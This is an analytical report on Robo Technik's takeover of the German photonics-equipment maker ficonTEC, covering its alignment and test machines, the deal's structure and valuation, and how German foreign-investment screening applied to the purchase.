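# Robo Technik's takeover of ficonTEC and China's access to photonics assembly tools

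## What ficonTEC's machines do and why AI clusters need them

ficonTEC, based in Achim near Bremen, builds machines that align, assemble and test optical chips and the modules that contain them. The name covers two German companies, ficonTEC Service GmbH and ficonTEC Automation GmbH, with their subsidiaries. A Chinese consortium bought 93.03% of the business in a deal that ficonTEC's shareholders approved in 2019, and Robo Technik (罗博特科), a Shenzhen-listed maker of solar-cell automation equipment from Suzhou, took full ownership in May 2025.

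### From copper to light

A large AI model needs more computation and memory than one processor can supply, so operators spread the work over many processors that constantly exchange data. Copper cables carry this data well over short distances. Robo Technik argues in *Industry Overview*, the market chapter of its May 2026 draft prospectus for a Hong Kong listing, that copper begins to reach its limits in clusters of more than 256 nodes with links of 800 gigabits per second. The signal fades with distance, the cables heat up, and larger clusters need more of them.

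Optical links avoid most of this. An optical transceiver, or optical module, at each end of the fibre turns electrical signals into light and back. A laser supplies the light, a modulator varies it in step with the data, and a photodetector at the receiving end converts it into current. The conventional transceiver is a small unit that plugs into the front of a switch or server, and a technician can replace it on its own. It reaches 800 gigabits or 1.6 terabits per second by running several channels in parallel.

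In silicon photonics, chipmakers form the optical circuit's light channels, modulators and detectors on silicon with the methods they already use for electronics, whereas a conventional module combines many separate optical parts. Many plug-in modules contain a silicon photonics chip. 罗博特科 (2023), answering questions from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange in December 2023, cited a forecast by the market researcher LightCounting that such modules would grow from 24% of the market in 2022 to 44% in 2027.

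Co-packaged optics (CPO) moves the optical parts from the plug-in module into the same package as the switch or processor chip, so the electrical signal travels a much shorter distance and needs less power. Estimates of the saving vary widely. *行業概覽*, the October 2025 Chinese version of the market chapter, cites Broadcom for a cut of up to 70% in total system power and Nvidia for a 3.5-fold gain in power efficiency. Both companies sell the technology. A Chinese broker's report, *并购全球耦合封装设备龙头 ficonTEC，布局硅光+CPO百亿赛道* (2025), gives a saving of only 25% to 30%. According to the same report, Nvidia planned its first co-packaged switches for the second half of 2025 and Ethernet versions for the second half of 2026. Robo Technik's prospectus drafts place large-scale use in 2027 or 2028.

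Silicon photonics and co-packaged optics both make assembly harder. Light often enters and leaves a silicon chip through a spot smaller than the core of a fibre. In a co-packaged device, a bad optical joint sits next to an expensive processor and can't be unplugged.

### Active alignment

ficonTEC's main product is a machine for active alignment: positioning a fibre, lens or chip while measuring the light that gets through, then fixing it where the signal is strongest. A typical cycle runs as follows.

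1. A vacuum tool or gripper picks up the part, and cameras guide it to within a few micrometres of its place.
2. With a laser switched on, the machine moves the part in a spiral or a grid until a detector registers some light. Engineers call this "first light".
3. The machine then searches for the peak. It makes small moves along three axes and small rotations about them, keeps the changes that raise the signal, and stops when every further change lowers it.
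4. It fixes the part there, using glue that hardens under ultraviolet light or heat, solder, or laser welds.
5. It measures the light again, because glue shrinks as it hardens and metal contracts as it cools. Some welding machines can bend a shifted part back into line. Otherwise the factory scraps the device or sends it for costly manual repair.

Passive alignment is the cheaper alternative. The machine uses a camera to line up marks on the two parts without sending light through them, which is faster but doesn't test how well the joint transmits light.

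The cost of a small error follows from the shape of the beam. Light in a standard fibre has roughly a Gaussian profile, brightest at the centre and fading smoothly outwards. Its radius w is the distance at which the intensity has fallen to about 13.5% of the peak. The share of light that passes from one beam into another equals the square of the overlap between their fields. For two identical beams with fields proportional to exp(−r²/w²), a sideways offset d reduces the overlap to exp(−d²/2w²). Squaring that gives

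efficiency = exp(−d²/w²)

or, in decibels, a loss of 4.34 × d²/w². (Decibels are a logarithmic measure; 3 dB means half the light.) The formula leaves out tilt, gaps and reflections, all of which add to the loss.

If two standard fibres (w = 5.2 µm) are offset by 1 µm, a thousandth of a millimetre, the joint loses about 0.16 dB, or less than 4% of the light. At a small silicon-chip spot (w = 1.5 µm), the same offset loses about 1.9 dB, or 36%. Light that crosses two such joints, one into the fibre and one out of it, arrives at 41% of its original strength. Keeping the loss at each joint to 0.1 dB or less allows an offset of 0.8 µm between the fibres but only 0.23 µm at the chip.

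The machines adjust angles as well as positions because rotation matters once a module has many fibres. In a row of sixteen fibres spaced 127 µm apart, a twist of 0.03 degrees about the centre moves the outermost fibres by half a micrometre. At the 1.5 µm spot, those fibres lose about half a decibel, even if the middle of the row is perfectly aligned.

### Machines for placing, testing and inspecting

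Alignment is one step among several, and ficonTEC sells equipment for most of the others. Chip-placement machines set a laser or an optical chip on its base and bond it. Wafer and die testers send light and current through a circuit, first while it is part of a silicon disc, or wafer, and again after it is cut into a separate piece, or die. Inspection machines photograph chips to find cracks, chipped edges and dust. ficonTEC also builds flexible platforms for laboratories and machines that stack high-power laser bars. One control program, Process Control Master, runs all this equipment.

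Testing matters more in photonics than in ordinary electronics. A speck of dust or a slight misalignment can block a light path entirely, and repair after assembly is difficult and expensive. Photonic chips therefore have well below the yields of electronic ones, and manufacturers need to test at wafer, die, chip and module level, both during and after assembly. The table follows the production sequence in *Industry Overview* and adds the type of machine ficonTEC offers for each step.

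| Production step | What happens | ficonTEC machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer-level test | Probes check the circuits before cutting; the factory trims and cleans them | Wafer tester |
| Wafer-level hybridisation | The factory joins other components to the wafer | Wafer tester, to screen out early defects |
| Singulation and sorting | The factory cuts the wafer into dies and sorts them | Optical inspection |
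| Die-level test | Probes check each die | Die tester |
| Chiplet hybridisation | A machine joins optical and electronic dies | Assembly machine, then chip tester |
| Fibre preparation | A machine strips, cuts and aligns the fibres | Fibre machine |
| End-of-line test | A tester checks the complete module, including the switch chip | Module tester |

Engineers call each test of a co-packaged device an "insertion" and number the insertions in order. 中财网's *罗博特科CPO测试全链覆盖 光电子订单激增24.5亿* (2026), drawing on broker research, reported in September that ficonTEC had equipment for insertions 2 to 4 and that most current demand was for insertion 3. The fully automatic system for insertion 4, the most expensive of the set, was still in the introduction phase.

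ficonTEC's sales mix has moved in the same direction. Of the 140 machines it sold in 2023, 108 were for assembly and 15 for testing, and the testers brought in about a tenth of machine revenue. In Robo Technik's accounts for 2025, which include ficonTEC from May, testers made up 32 of the 119 photonics machines sold and 40% of the revenue from them.

### The published specifications

Almost every performance figure in circulation goes back to the owner. In the December 2023 filing 罗博特科 claimed a linear motion precision of 5 nanometres and a coupling repeatability of 20 nanometres, meaning that the machine returns to the same optical position within that distance. It also claimed the following:

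- over 1,000 machines delivered worldwide;
- chip placement to within 1 µm, and 0.5 µm after soldering;
- wafer probes that couple light through the edge of a chip as well as from above, using trenches less than 70 µm wide;
- 24 items of know-how, meaning unpatented technical knowledge, and no patent applications on the core technology.

The installed base was more than 1,200 systems at the end of 2025, according to newer figures from Robo Technik. The number of know-how items was still 24. Some newer parts do have patent protection, including the temperature-controlled wafer holder in a double-sided tester launched in March 2025.

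Robo Technik's later English wording for the 5 nm figure is "linear motion resolution", which normally means the smallest step a stage can make, not the accuracy of a part's position after the glue has set. The October 2025 market chapter compares the 5 nm with about 100 nm for competitors, but by the overlap formula an error of 100 nm adds only 0.02 dB of loss at the 1.5 µm spot. Finer steps may still help a machine find the peak quickly, align many channels at once or correct for shrinkage. A buyer would learn more from yield and cycle time on a working production line, but Robo Technik has published little on either.

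The comparison for optical inspection has a similar weakness, because it sets ficonTEC's best figure against the full range for other companies. *行業概覽* says ficonTEC's machines detect defects down to 0.5 µm and gives a range of 0.7 to 2 µm for the industry. Two years earlier, 罗博特科 had said the smallest defect that ficonTEC's machines could detect was 0.5 to 2 µm.

### Who buys the machines

Robo Technik named Intel, Cisco, Broadcom, Nvidia, TSMC and Huawei as ficonTEC customers, along with the network-equipment maker Ciena, the optical-component maker Lumentum, the laser makers nLight and Jenoptik, the car supplier Valeo, and Velodyne, which made laser sensors for vehicles.

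*关于罗博特科智能科技股份有限公司发行股份及支付现金购买资产并募集配套资金之独立财务顾问报告* (2025), by 东方证券, Robo Technik's financial adviser on the purchase, gives ficonTEC's sales to some of these companies. The adviser notes that the parties to the deal supplied its material. Intel was ficonTEC's largest customer in 2022, with RMB 56.4 million, or about a fifth of revenue. It then dropped out of the top five, having taken delivery of its machines and agreed in 2023 to sell its plug-in module business to the contract manufacturer Jabil. Ciena led in 2023 with RMB 45.0 million, ahead of Broadcom with RMB 34.7 million. In the first seven months of 2024, Cisco was first with RMB 17.7 million, Robo Technik itself was second, and Nvidia, buying through its networking subsidiary Mellanox, was third with RMB 13.2 million.

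Changes of this size are normal for capital equipment, which customers buy in batches when they build a line. Orders in hand are therefore a better guide to the near future. On 31 July 2024 ficonTEC had €24.3 million of undelivered orders from Nvidia and €18.0 million from Valeo. Huawei and TSMC are not among the five largest customers in any of these periods, so their place on the customer list shows that a business relationship exists but not how large it is. For 2025 Robo Technik no longer names customers. Its two largest photonics customers, one based in Canada and one in the United States, bought RMB 284.6 million of equipment between them.

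### Rivals and the claim to world leadership

Robo Technik calls ficonTEC the world's largest supplier of equipment for making silicon photonics devices. The ranking comes from CIC, a consultancy that Robo Technik paid RMB 477,000 for its market report. For 2024 CIC gives ficonTEC a share of about 25.5%. In *行業概覽* the next four suppliers appear only by letter:

| Supplier | Share of 2024 revenue | Description |
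|---|---|---|
| ficonTEC | 25.5% | Full range of assembly and test machines |
| Company A | 21.2% | US test and measurement company, founded in 1993, listed on Nasdaq |
| Company B | 19.3% | Private US maker of bonding and alignment equipment, founded in 1984 |
| Company C | 12.4% | Taiwanese maker of probe cards and optical testers, founded in 1995 |
| Company D | 9.2% | Singapore-based maker of packaging equipment, founded in 1975, listed in Hong Kong |

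The descriptions of A, C and D fit FormFactor, MPI Corporation and ASMPT, though CIC does not confirm this. In the December 2023 filing, Robo Technik justified the purchase price by comparing ficonTEC with Mycronic of Sweden, Camtek of Israel and the US companies KLA and Teradyne. It chose them because they are listed companies in semiconductor packaging and testing, so they are not necessarily direct competitors in fibre alignment.

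ficonTEC's lead over Company A is narrow and depends on what is counted. CIC credits ficonTEC with about RMB 0.5 billion of silicon photonics revenue in 2024, but the company's entire revenue that year was RMB 504.9 million, and some of its machines assemble car cameras, satellite components and high-power lasers. Excluding sales of those machines, it might not rank first. In the wider market for photonics manufacturing equipment, which CIC puts at RMB 8.5 billion, the same revenue is a share of about 6%. The claim that ficonTEC is the only supplier of "ultra-high-precision" machines for volume production also depends on where the category begins, because the threshold of 10 nm falls between ficonTEC's 5 nm and its competitors' 100 nm.

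Other endorsements add little. UCF Incubator's *ficonTEC*, an undated profile from the University of Central Florida, describes the company as a "recognized market leader", but the university hosts a ficonTEC laboratory and may not be impartial. Finet, a Hong Kong financial news service, quotes the broker Soochow Securities calling ficonTEC a core supplier of alignment machines to Nvidia. The order book makes that plausible but doesn't show what share of Nvidia's machines comes from other suppliers.

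The evidence does support calling ficonTEC an established supplier to several of the largest makers of optical networking equipment, with an unusually broad range of machines. Its position in China may be stronger still. 格隆匯's *羅博特科(300757.SZ):ficonTEC的耦合設備可提供納米級精準定位及耦合技術* reports that Robo Technik, which has an interest in the matter, told investors that China imports most of its fully automatic high-precision alignment machines and that domestic production still relies largely on manual or semi-automatic equipment. No other company from mainland China is among CIC's top five, though the remaining 12% of the market could include smaller Chinese toolmakers. Competition is also growing. According to *行業概覽*, leading semiconductor equipment companies have been moving into photonics since 2025 through acquisitions and partnerships, though they have set no firm dates for commercial products.

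## How Robo Technik bought ficonTEC in two steps

Robo Technik took almost six years to gain full ownership of ficonTEC. The Chinese consortium bought 93.03% of ficonTEC between 2019 and 2023 through Feikong Taike (斐控泰克), a Suzhou company in which Robo Technik held a minority stake. In 2025 Robo Technik bought out the other investors and acquired the remaining 6.97% from the German seller, ELAS Technologies Investment GmbH.

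### The first purchase, 2019 to 2023

Feikong Taike had no business except holding ficonTEC. In August 2019 it agreed to pay €17,000 for a Luxembourg company with no operations. The Luxembourg company then paid €28,000 for a similar German company, now called MicroXtechnik Investment GmbH. On 6 September 2019 MicroXtechnik signed a contract with ELAS to buy all of ficonTEC for €135 million. Dai Jun (戴军), the chairman and controlling shareholder of Robo Technik, is managing director of both holding companies.

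Feikong Taike's shareholders approved the purchase on 21 October 2019, according to 罗博特科's lawyers, about six weeks after the signing. The parties then amended the contract several times, and ELAS handed over its shares in three batches. 罗博特科's adviser gives the dates and prices:

| Transfer | Stake in ficonTEC | Price | Feikong Taike's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2020 | 18.52% | €25.0 million | 18.52% |
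| 12 November 2020 | 61.48% | €74.7 million | 80% |
| 27 April 2023 | 13.03% | €25.9 million | 93.03% |

The German economics ministry cleared the purchase in September 2020, before the transfer that gave Feikong Taike a majority. The three prices add up to €125.6 million, which is 93.03% of the original €135 million. In October 2020 the parties cut the price of the second batch by €8.3 million, but in 2022 they set the price of the last 20% high enough to restore the original total, so ELAS only had to wait longer for part of its money.

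In November 2022 the two sides agreed to leave 6.97% of ficonTEC for a second purchase. They set one price if Robo Technik paid in new shares and a higher one if MicroXtechnik paid in cash. Robo Technik's board approved the second purchase nine months later.

### The owners of Feikong Taike

Feikong Taike's shareholders put 1.01 billion yuan into the company between 2019 and 2023. Robo Technik's controlling shareholders promised to buy out five of them, with a fixed yearly return, if no other buyer appeared.

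| Owner | Stake | Paid in (million yuan) | Promised yearly return on buyback | Price in the second purchase (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jianguang Guangzhi | 20.79% | 210 | 6% | 237.3, cash |
| Robo Technik, through a subsidiary | 18.82% | 190 | none | kept its stake |
| Suzhou Industrial Park fund | 14.85% | 150 | 10% | 169.5, cash |
| Nantong Nengda | 11.88% | 120 | none | 135.6, cash |
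| Yongxin Ronghe | 10.89% | 110 | 6% | 124.3, shares |
| Chaoyue Moore | 10.89% | 110 | 6% | 124.3, shares |
| Shangrong Baoying | 9.90% | 100 | 10% | 113.0, shares |
| Changzhou Puhua | 1.98% | 20 | none | 22.6, shares |

The shareholders' agreement gave three owners vetoes. The Suzhou Industrial Park fund could veto the site of any factory that ficonTEC's owners built in China, so local industrial policy had a role in the deal from the start. The fund and Jianguang Guangzhi could each block asset disposals and certain changes to the company's charter. Robo Technik's subsidiary could veto the appointment or replacement of Feikong Taike's executive director, a post Dai Jun held.

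The legal buyer was MicroXtechnik, so a trade-press report in February 2021 was at best simplifying when it presented the deal as an investment agreement with Robo Technik. By then, Robo Technik's subsidiary had supplied only 150 million of the 850 million yuan in Feikong Taike. Feikong Taike owned 80% of ficonTEC, which gave the subsidiary an indirect share of about 14%. The report was closer to the truth about who led the project, since Robo Technik's own lawyers describe the buyers as a Chinese consortium headed by Dai Jun.

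### The second purchase and its approvals

Robo Technik's board approved an outline of the second purchase on 25 August 2023, three days after Feikong Taike had paid ELAS the last instalment for the first. Robo Technik signed agreements that day with the seven other owners of Feikong Taike and with ELAS. Its shareholders approved the full plan on 12 October. Because the company was paying partly in new shares, it also needed clearance from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange and registration with the China Securities Regulatory Commission.

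The exchange sent its first questions in November 2023, and Robo Technik answered in December. The review continued through 2024. Shortly before the case went to the committee that decides on such acquisitions, the financial adviser, 东方证券 (2024), was still answering a letter from the exchange's review centre dated 23 December 2024.

The committee did not clear the purchase in January 2025. In a letter dated 6 January it asked Robo Technik to explain two matters further:

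- whether Dai Jun or people connected with him had promised other parties buybacks or investment returns, whether he or Robo Technik had already controlled ficonTEC after the first purchase, and whether the two purchases formed a single package;
- the risks of managing a foreign business and of writing down goodwill.

In its letter, the committee raised concerns about side agreements, control and financial risk, but did not object to ficonTEC's technology or to foreign ownership rules. Robo Technik replied in March with more detail on the promises and a new profit guarantee from Dai Jun. Shareholders voted on the revised plan on 8 April. According to 罗博特科's *2025年第二次临时股东会决议公告* (2025), those who took part held 12.30% of the voting shares and rejected none of the motions. Dai Jun controlled 36.73% of the company, so the 12.30% must have excluded most or all of his votes.

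The exchange cleared the deal later in April. Robo Technik received the securities regulator's registration on 29 April and completed the transfer of the stakes by 7 May, as Dongfang Securities' *Independent Financial Advisor's Verification Opinion on the Performance Commitment* records.

### Whether the two purchases were one plan

Under Chinese accounting rules, a company normally treats several transactions as one if they meet any of four conditions: the parties agreed to them together or with the other transactions in mind; all of them are needed to achieve a complete commercial result; one depends on another; or one makes economic sense only in combination with the rest. Robo Technik's lawyers argue that none of these applies. Different bodies approved the two purchases, four years apart, and neither purchase was contractually conditional on the other. ELAS and the consortium settled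 the first price in a competitive sale, while the second price followed an appraisal. The investors could also have sold ficonTEC to someone else or listed it separately.

The early promises weaken this argument. Dai Jun, his fellow shareholder Wang Hongjun (王宏军) and Dai's holding company promised to buy back Jianguang Guangzhi's stake if they failed to bring ficonTEC into Robo Technik, sell the stake or list the business separately. Their agreement with Jianguang Guangzhi dates from September 2019 and October 2020. The Suzhou Industrial Park fund's agreement of February 2020 provided for a sale to a listed company controlled by Dai and Wang. Chaoyue Moore could choose between cash and shares if the buyer was a listed company connected with Dai.

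So a sale to Robo Technik was an expected exit from early on, and some investors apparently preferred it. But there was no binding plan, since the early agreements set no date or price for it, and the investors negotiated buybacks because it might never happen. The lawyers have a reasonable case on the accounting test, but their description of the second purchase as an independent decision is harder to accept.

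The evidence on control is also mixed. No shareholder held more than 30% of Feikong Taike, where ordinary decisions needed a majority and major ones two-thirds. The owners had no agreement to vote together. At ficonTEC, two long-standing managers, Torsten Vahrenkamp and Matthias Trinker, still ran daily operations. But Dai was Feikong Taike's executive director, and the other owners couldn't replace him without the consent of Robo Technik's subsidiary. He was also one of ficonTEC's three managing directors, who had to make decisions unanimously or refer them to shareholders. In February 2024 his holding company guaranteed up to 50 million yuan of ficonTEC's bank loans. Dai had more influence than an 18.82% stake would suggest, although the other owners together could outvote Robo Technik on most questions.

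All five investors suspended their buyback rights before Robo Technik's board approved the full plan in September 2023. By March 2025 four of them had cancelled those rights retroactively. The fifth, Jianguang Guangzhi, also cancelled its old agreement but signed a new one with much the same economic effect. Dai's side promised Jianguang its investment back plus 6% a year. If the second purchase succeeded, they would make up any shortfall in the cash price. If it failed, they would buy the stake for the promised amount.

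Jianguang paid in 50 million yuan in October 2019 and 160 million in autumn 2020. With 6% simple interest, that would have come to about 270 million yuan by May 2025, roughly 33 million more than the price of 237.3 million. Dai's side would therefore owe Jianguang the difference. Robo Technik was not a party to the promises, so the cost falls on its controlling shareholders.

### Price, valuation and goodwill

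Robo Technik agreed to pay 1,011.77 million yuan for the stakes it did not own. Of this, 926.67 million was for 81.18% of Feikong Taike and 85.10 million was for ELAS's 6.97% of ficonTEC. The total consisted of 627.5 million in cash and 384.2 million in new Robo Technik shares. Every Chinese seller received about 13% more than it had paid in, regardless of when it invested.

The price was based on an appraisal that valued ficonTEC at €160 million, or about 1,221 million yuan, as of 30 April 2023. That was 100 times ficonTEC's book equity of €1.6 million on the same date. Book equity is a poor guide to the company's value, because it owned no land or buildings and its know-how barely appeared on its balance sheet, where intangible assets came to about 1 million yuan in July 2024. The 2019 contract had already valued the business at €135 million. Earnings are a better test, and the price was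 still high by that measure, at about 42 times ficonTEC's 2023 net profit of €3.8 million.

The sellers who took shares did much better than the headline price implies. Robo Technik based the issue price on its share price before August 2023 and, after adjusting for dividends and bonus shares, issued 9,581,778 shares at 40.10 yuan each. By November 2024 its share price had risen enough to trigger a clause allowing a new issue price, but the board kept the old one. In the placement that helped fund the cash payment, Robo Technik sold 3,072,245 shares to other investors at 124.99 yuan each (罗博特科, 2025). At that price the sellers' shares were worth about 1.2 billion yuan, three times their value in the contract, although the sellers had to hold them for a year.

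The placement raised 384.0 million yuan, or 358.4 million after fees, according to Dongfang Securities' *Special Verification Report on the Storage, Management, and Use of Funds Raised*. Robo Technik had to fund the remaining cash price, about 269 million yuan, from other sources.

Before completion, the company estimated that the purchase would add 1,092 million yuan of goodwill to its accounts. Goodwill is the amount by which the purchase price exceeds the fair value of the acquired assets minus debts. The company must test it every year and record a loss if the business is worth less than expected, rather than write it off gradually. The estimate equaled 61% of the combined group's net assets in July 2024. A 5% write-down of the goodwill would have turned the group's pro forma profit of 32 million yuan for the first seven months of 2024 into a loss of 22 million.

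The estimate also values the new shares at 40.10 yuan each. Using their market price on completion would raise the estimate, and with it the amount Robo Technik might have to write down if ficonTEC underperforms.

### Dai Jun's profit guarantee

The sellers gave no guarantee of ficonTEC's future profits, but Dai Jun gave one on 23 March 2025, after the committee's letter. He promised that ficonTEC would earn at least €58.145 million in total from 2025 to 2027, excluding one-off items. That figure is the sum of the appraiser's forecasts for the three years, which were €10.784 million, €20.375 million and €26.986 million.

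If ficonTEC falls short, Dai must pay Robo Technik in cash:

payment = (58.145 − actual profit) ÷ 58.145 × 1,011.77 million yuan

where profit is the three-year total in millions of euros. Suppose ficonTEC earns €40 million. The shortfall is €18.145 million, or 31.2% of the target, and Dai owes about 316 million yuan. A second test follows at the end of the period. If ficonTEC's value has fallen by more than he owes under the formula, he must pay the difference as well. His total liability cannot exceed the purchase price of 1,011.77 million yuan.

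In its resolution, Robo Technik's board describes the guarantee as voluntary protection for the company and its shareholders. The guarantee puts Dai's own money behind the forecast, but its value to other shareholders depends on his ability to pay. No payment is due until after 2027, even if a single year is very bad.

In the first year, 2025, ficonTEC made an adjusted loss of about €217,000, against the forecast profit of €10.784 million. Grant Thornton's *Audit Report on the Explanation of the Realization of 2025 Performance Commitments* (2026) puts the shortfall at €11.0 million. (English translations of the filings give these amounts 100 times too large, such as a loss of 21.71 million euros, apparently because the software mistranslated the Chinese unit for ten thousand as "million".) Robo Technik as a whole lost about 66 million yuan that year, according to Robotech's *Summary of the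 2025 Annual Report*.

The company told investors that ficonTEC had fallen short because it was developing several new applications with important customers, which lengthened deliveries and held back revenue (*Robotech*, 2026). If so, some of the missing profit should appear in 2026 and 2027. ficonTEC now needs to earn about €58.4 million in those two years to meet the target, 23% more than the appraiser forecast. If it only matches the forecasts, Dai will owe about 191 million yuan under the formula.

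## How German investment screening applied to the deal

The German economics ministry cleared the first purchase of ficonTEC in September 2020, a year after the buyers had signed the contract. For the second purchase, Robo Technik relied on advice from German lawyers that it did not have to notify the ministry. That advice is hard to reconcile with Germany's 2021 list of sensitive technologies, which includes tools for making and testing optical circuits.

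### The certificate of September 2020

Robo Technik's financial adviser, citing the German law firm CMS Hasche Sigle, reports that the ministry issued a certificate of non-objection on 4 September 2020. The certificate meant that the ministry had no security objection to Feikong Taike indirectly buying 100% of both ficonTEC companies. The adviser mentions no conditions and gives neither the ministry's reasons nor the date of the application. The buyers may have applied late, so the year between contract and certificate doesn't show how closely officials examined the deal.

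In November 2020 Feikong Taike's shareholders reduced the purchase to 80%, but the certificate's scope presumably allowed the company to rely on it for the shares it added in 2023 as well.

ELAS had already transferred the first 18.52% in May 2020. That was probably lawful, because the stake was below the 25% threshold for a review and buyers at the time could complete most purchases before clearance, at their own risk. Feikong Taike's investors paid in 693 million of their first 850 million yuan only after the certificate, between 23 September and 9 November 2020, which suggests that they were waiting for it.

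### How a review works

Investment screening is a government's review of foreign purchases of domestic companies for risks to security or public order. Germany's rules are in the Foreign Trade and Payments Act and its accompanying ordinance. A special procedure applies to makers of arms and certain security products, regardless of the foreign buyer's country. All other companies fall under the general procedure, which applies to buyers from outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. None of ficonTEC's known products appears to fall under the special procedure.

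Under the current version of the general procedure, a review runs as follows.

1. The parties sign a contract. If the company is on the list of sensitive activities and the stake is large enough, the buyer must notify the ministry without delay. Otherwise the buyer can apply for a certificate of non-objection or do nothing.
2. The ministry has two months to open a formal review. If it lets the time pass after a notification or an application, the purchase counts as cleared.
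3. If it opens a review, it asks for full documents and then has four months to decide. It can add three months in difficult cases, and the clock stops while it waits for more information or negotiates with the parties.
4. The ministry clears the purchase, allows it with conditions or prohibits it. Conditions might require the buyer to keep production in Germany or restrict its access to data. A prohibition needs the consent of the federal cabinet.

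The ministry can also open a review on its own initiative if the stake reaches the threshold. It must do so within two months of learning of the contract and within five years of the signing.

Parliament and the government tightened these rules several times between the two ficonTEC contracts:

| | First contract, September 2019 | Second contract, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes that allows a review | 25%; 10% for critical infrastructure and a few other activities | 25%; 20% for listed technologies; 10% for critical infrastructure and a few other activities |
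| Duty to notify for chipmaking tools | No | Yes, from 20% |
| Time to open a review | Three months | Two months |
| Test | Actual and sufficiently serious threat | Likely impairment |
| Completion before clearance | Allowed, at the buyer's risk | Prohibited if the buyer has a duty to notify |

In July 2020, seven weeks before the ficonTEC certificate, parliament changed the test, giving the ministry more room to act. The ministry had previously needed an actual threat to a fundamental interest of society, but it could now consider what a buyer might do in the future. The version officials applied probably depends on when they first learned of the contract.

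### Whether ficonTEC is on the 2021 list

The government added most of the technology categories in May 2021, including artificial intelligence, robots, quantum technology and semiconductors. The semiconductor category covers companies that develop or make electronic circuits, optical circuits on a substrate, or the tools for manufacturing, processing and testing either.

ficonTEC fits this description well. A silicon photonics chip is an optical circuit on a substrate, so ficonTEC's wafer and die testers are test tools of the kind on the list.

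A lawyer could argue for a narrower reading, because most of the category's examples come from the early stages of chipmaking, such as growing crystals, exposing wafers and etching, whereas ficonTEC's main business is joining fibres and lenses to finished chips. That argument might exclude the alignment machines, but not the testers. The testers' share of sales doesn't matter, because the category sets no minimum.

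Other categories fit ficonTEC less well. The categories for driverless vehicles and data networks mainly cover companies that make the vehicles, components and network equipment, whereas ficonTEC makes the machines that assemble some of these parts.

None of this applied to the first purchase. In September 2019, buyers had to notify the ministry only of acquisitions in critical infrastructure and a short list of related activities, such as cloud services and media, so the consortium almost certainly applied for a certificate voluntarily. Buyers do this because the certificate removes the risk that the ministry will intervene later.

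### The second purchase

According to Robo Technik's adviser, the law firm CMS reported that the second purchase did not fall under the German duty to notify. The adviser concludes that Robo Technik needed no foreign approval. Its account gives CMS's conclusion but not the reasoning, which can only be inferred.

CMS may have looked at ELAS's 6.97% stake separately, and that stake alone is below every threshold. It may have considered the 2020 certificate sufficient, because that already covered 100% of ficonTEC. Or it may have concluded that ficonTEC's machines were not on the list.

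The first two explanations both overlook the change of owner above Feikong Taike. The ministry cleared a purchase by a company in which no investor held more than 30%. Robo Technik's 18.82% of Feikong Taike gave it an economic interest of about 17.5% in ficonTEC. German rules count votes held through another company only if the buyer's stake in that company reaches the relevant threshold, which 18.82% does not. Under that rule, the takeover raised Robo Technik's countable votes in ficonTEC from none to all. German law covers indirect purchases, and the exception for reorganisations within a group requires common ownership that Robo Technik and the selling funds did not have.

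Under the wording of the rules, Robo Technik probably should have notified the ministry, unless CMS had a good reason to place ficonTEC outside the semiconductor category. CMS may have had such a reason, or an informal answer from the ministry. If notification was required, the transfer of shares has no legal effect in Germany until the ministry clears it, and parties who let the buyer use its votes before then can face criminal penalties.

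Even without a duty to notify, the ministry could have reviewed the second purchase on its own initiative, since Robo Technik was acquiring far more than 25%. It had two months from learning of the contract to open a review, and could not open one after August 2028. The deal was announced in China in August 2023, but that doesn't prove that the responsible officials in Berlin knew of it. The ministry had much less power over the first purchase, because it would have needed grounds to withdraw the certificate, such as false information in the application, before it could reopen the case.

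Some ownership changes were too small for the ministry to review separately. When Nantong Nengda joined Feikong Taike in April 2023, for example, its stake was below every threshold that could apply to ficonTEC. Germany's thresholds work well when one buyer takes a large stake, but officials get little warning from them when a consortium's members change gradually.

### Prohibitions in other cases

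Germany blocked several Chinese purchases in the same period. Comparing them with the ficonTEC deal helps show how the buyer, the product and the date each affected the outcome.

In December 2020, three months after the ficonTEC certificate, the cabinet prohibited the sale of IMST, a radio-technology company in Kamp-Lintfort with expertise in satellite communications, radar and 5G. The buyer, Addsino, belonged to the state-owned missile and space group CASIC. The buyer's military parent and IMST's satellite work are documented differences from the ficonTEC case. These differences may explain why the outcomes differed, which is an inference, but a reasonable one because the decisions came so close together.

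The product matters more in the two cases of November 2022. The cabinet stopped the chipmaker Elmos from selling its Dortmund factory for €85 million to Silex, the Swedish subsidiary of a Chinese company. Shortly before, Elmos had said it expected approval. On the same day, the cabinet blocked a Chinese investment in a second company, which it did not name. The press identified the company as ERS Electronic, near Munich, which makes equipment that heats and cools wafers during testing.

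ERS is the closest match to ficonTEC because both companies supply tools for testing semiconductor wafers. The documented difference between the two cases is their date. By late 2022, the 2021 list was in force and the government was openly worried about dependence on China for chip technology. A first bid for ficonTEC in 2022 would probably have met much stronger resistance than the 2020 bid did, but one similar case isn't enough to prove that the cabinet would have blocked it.

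Courts can overturn the ministry's prohibitions. In April 2022 the government prohibited the sale of Heyer Medical, a maker of ventilators and anaesthesia equipment, to Aeonmed of Beijing. The Berlin Administrative Court overturned the prohibition on procedural grounds in November 2023, while Robo Technik's second purchase was awaiting approval in Shenzhen. The ruling gave officials a reason to be careful about intervening late, although there is no evidence that it influenced their handling of ficonTEC.

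### Was clearance justified?

The best argument for clearing the first purchase is that ficonTEC was a small machine builder in a young market in 2020. It ran no critical infrastructure, and its customers could buy at least some of the same equipment from competitors in the United States and Asia. The buyers also promised growth. Wiley Industry News (2021) reported that the investment would pay for expansion in Europe, the United States and Asia and at least double revenue within a short time.

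The promise of new money for ficonTEC deserves some scepticism, because the consortium paid ELAS for existing shares and the registered capital of the two ficonTEC companies stayed at €525,000 throughout. Robo Technik's adviser says ficonTEC met most of its funding needs with bank loans, and at the end of July 2024 it had 94.7 million yuan of short-term loans and only 12.1 million in cash. Sales still grew by about 81%, from 279 million yuan in 2021 to 505 million in 2024.

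The first argument for a stricter review is the purpose of the purchase. In the April 2025 report, the adviser says the deal aims, among other things, to end foreign control of key photonics equipment and solve a "chokepoint" problem for China, and links this to trade friction with the United States. A screening authority would want to know whether a buyer intends to run a German company or move its abilities elsewhere. By December 2024, Robo Technik had a written plan to copy ficonTEC's designs and know-how to China.

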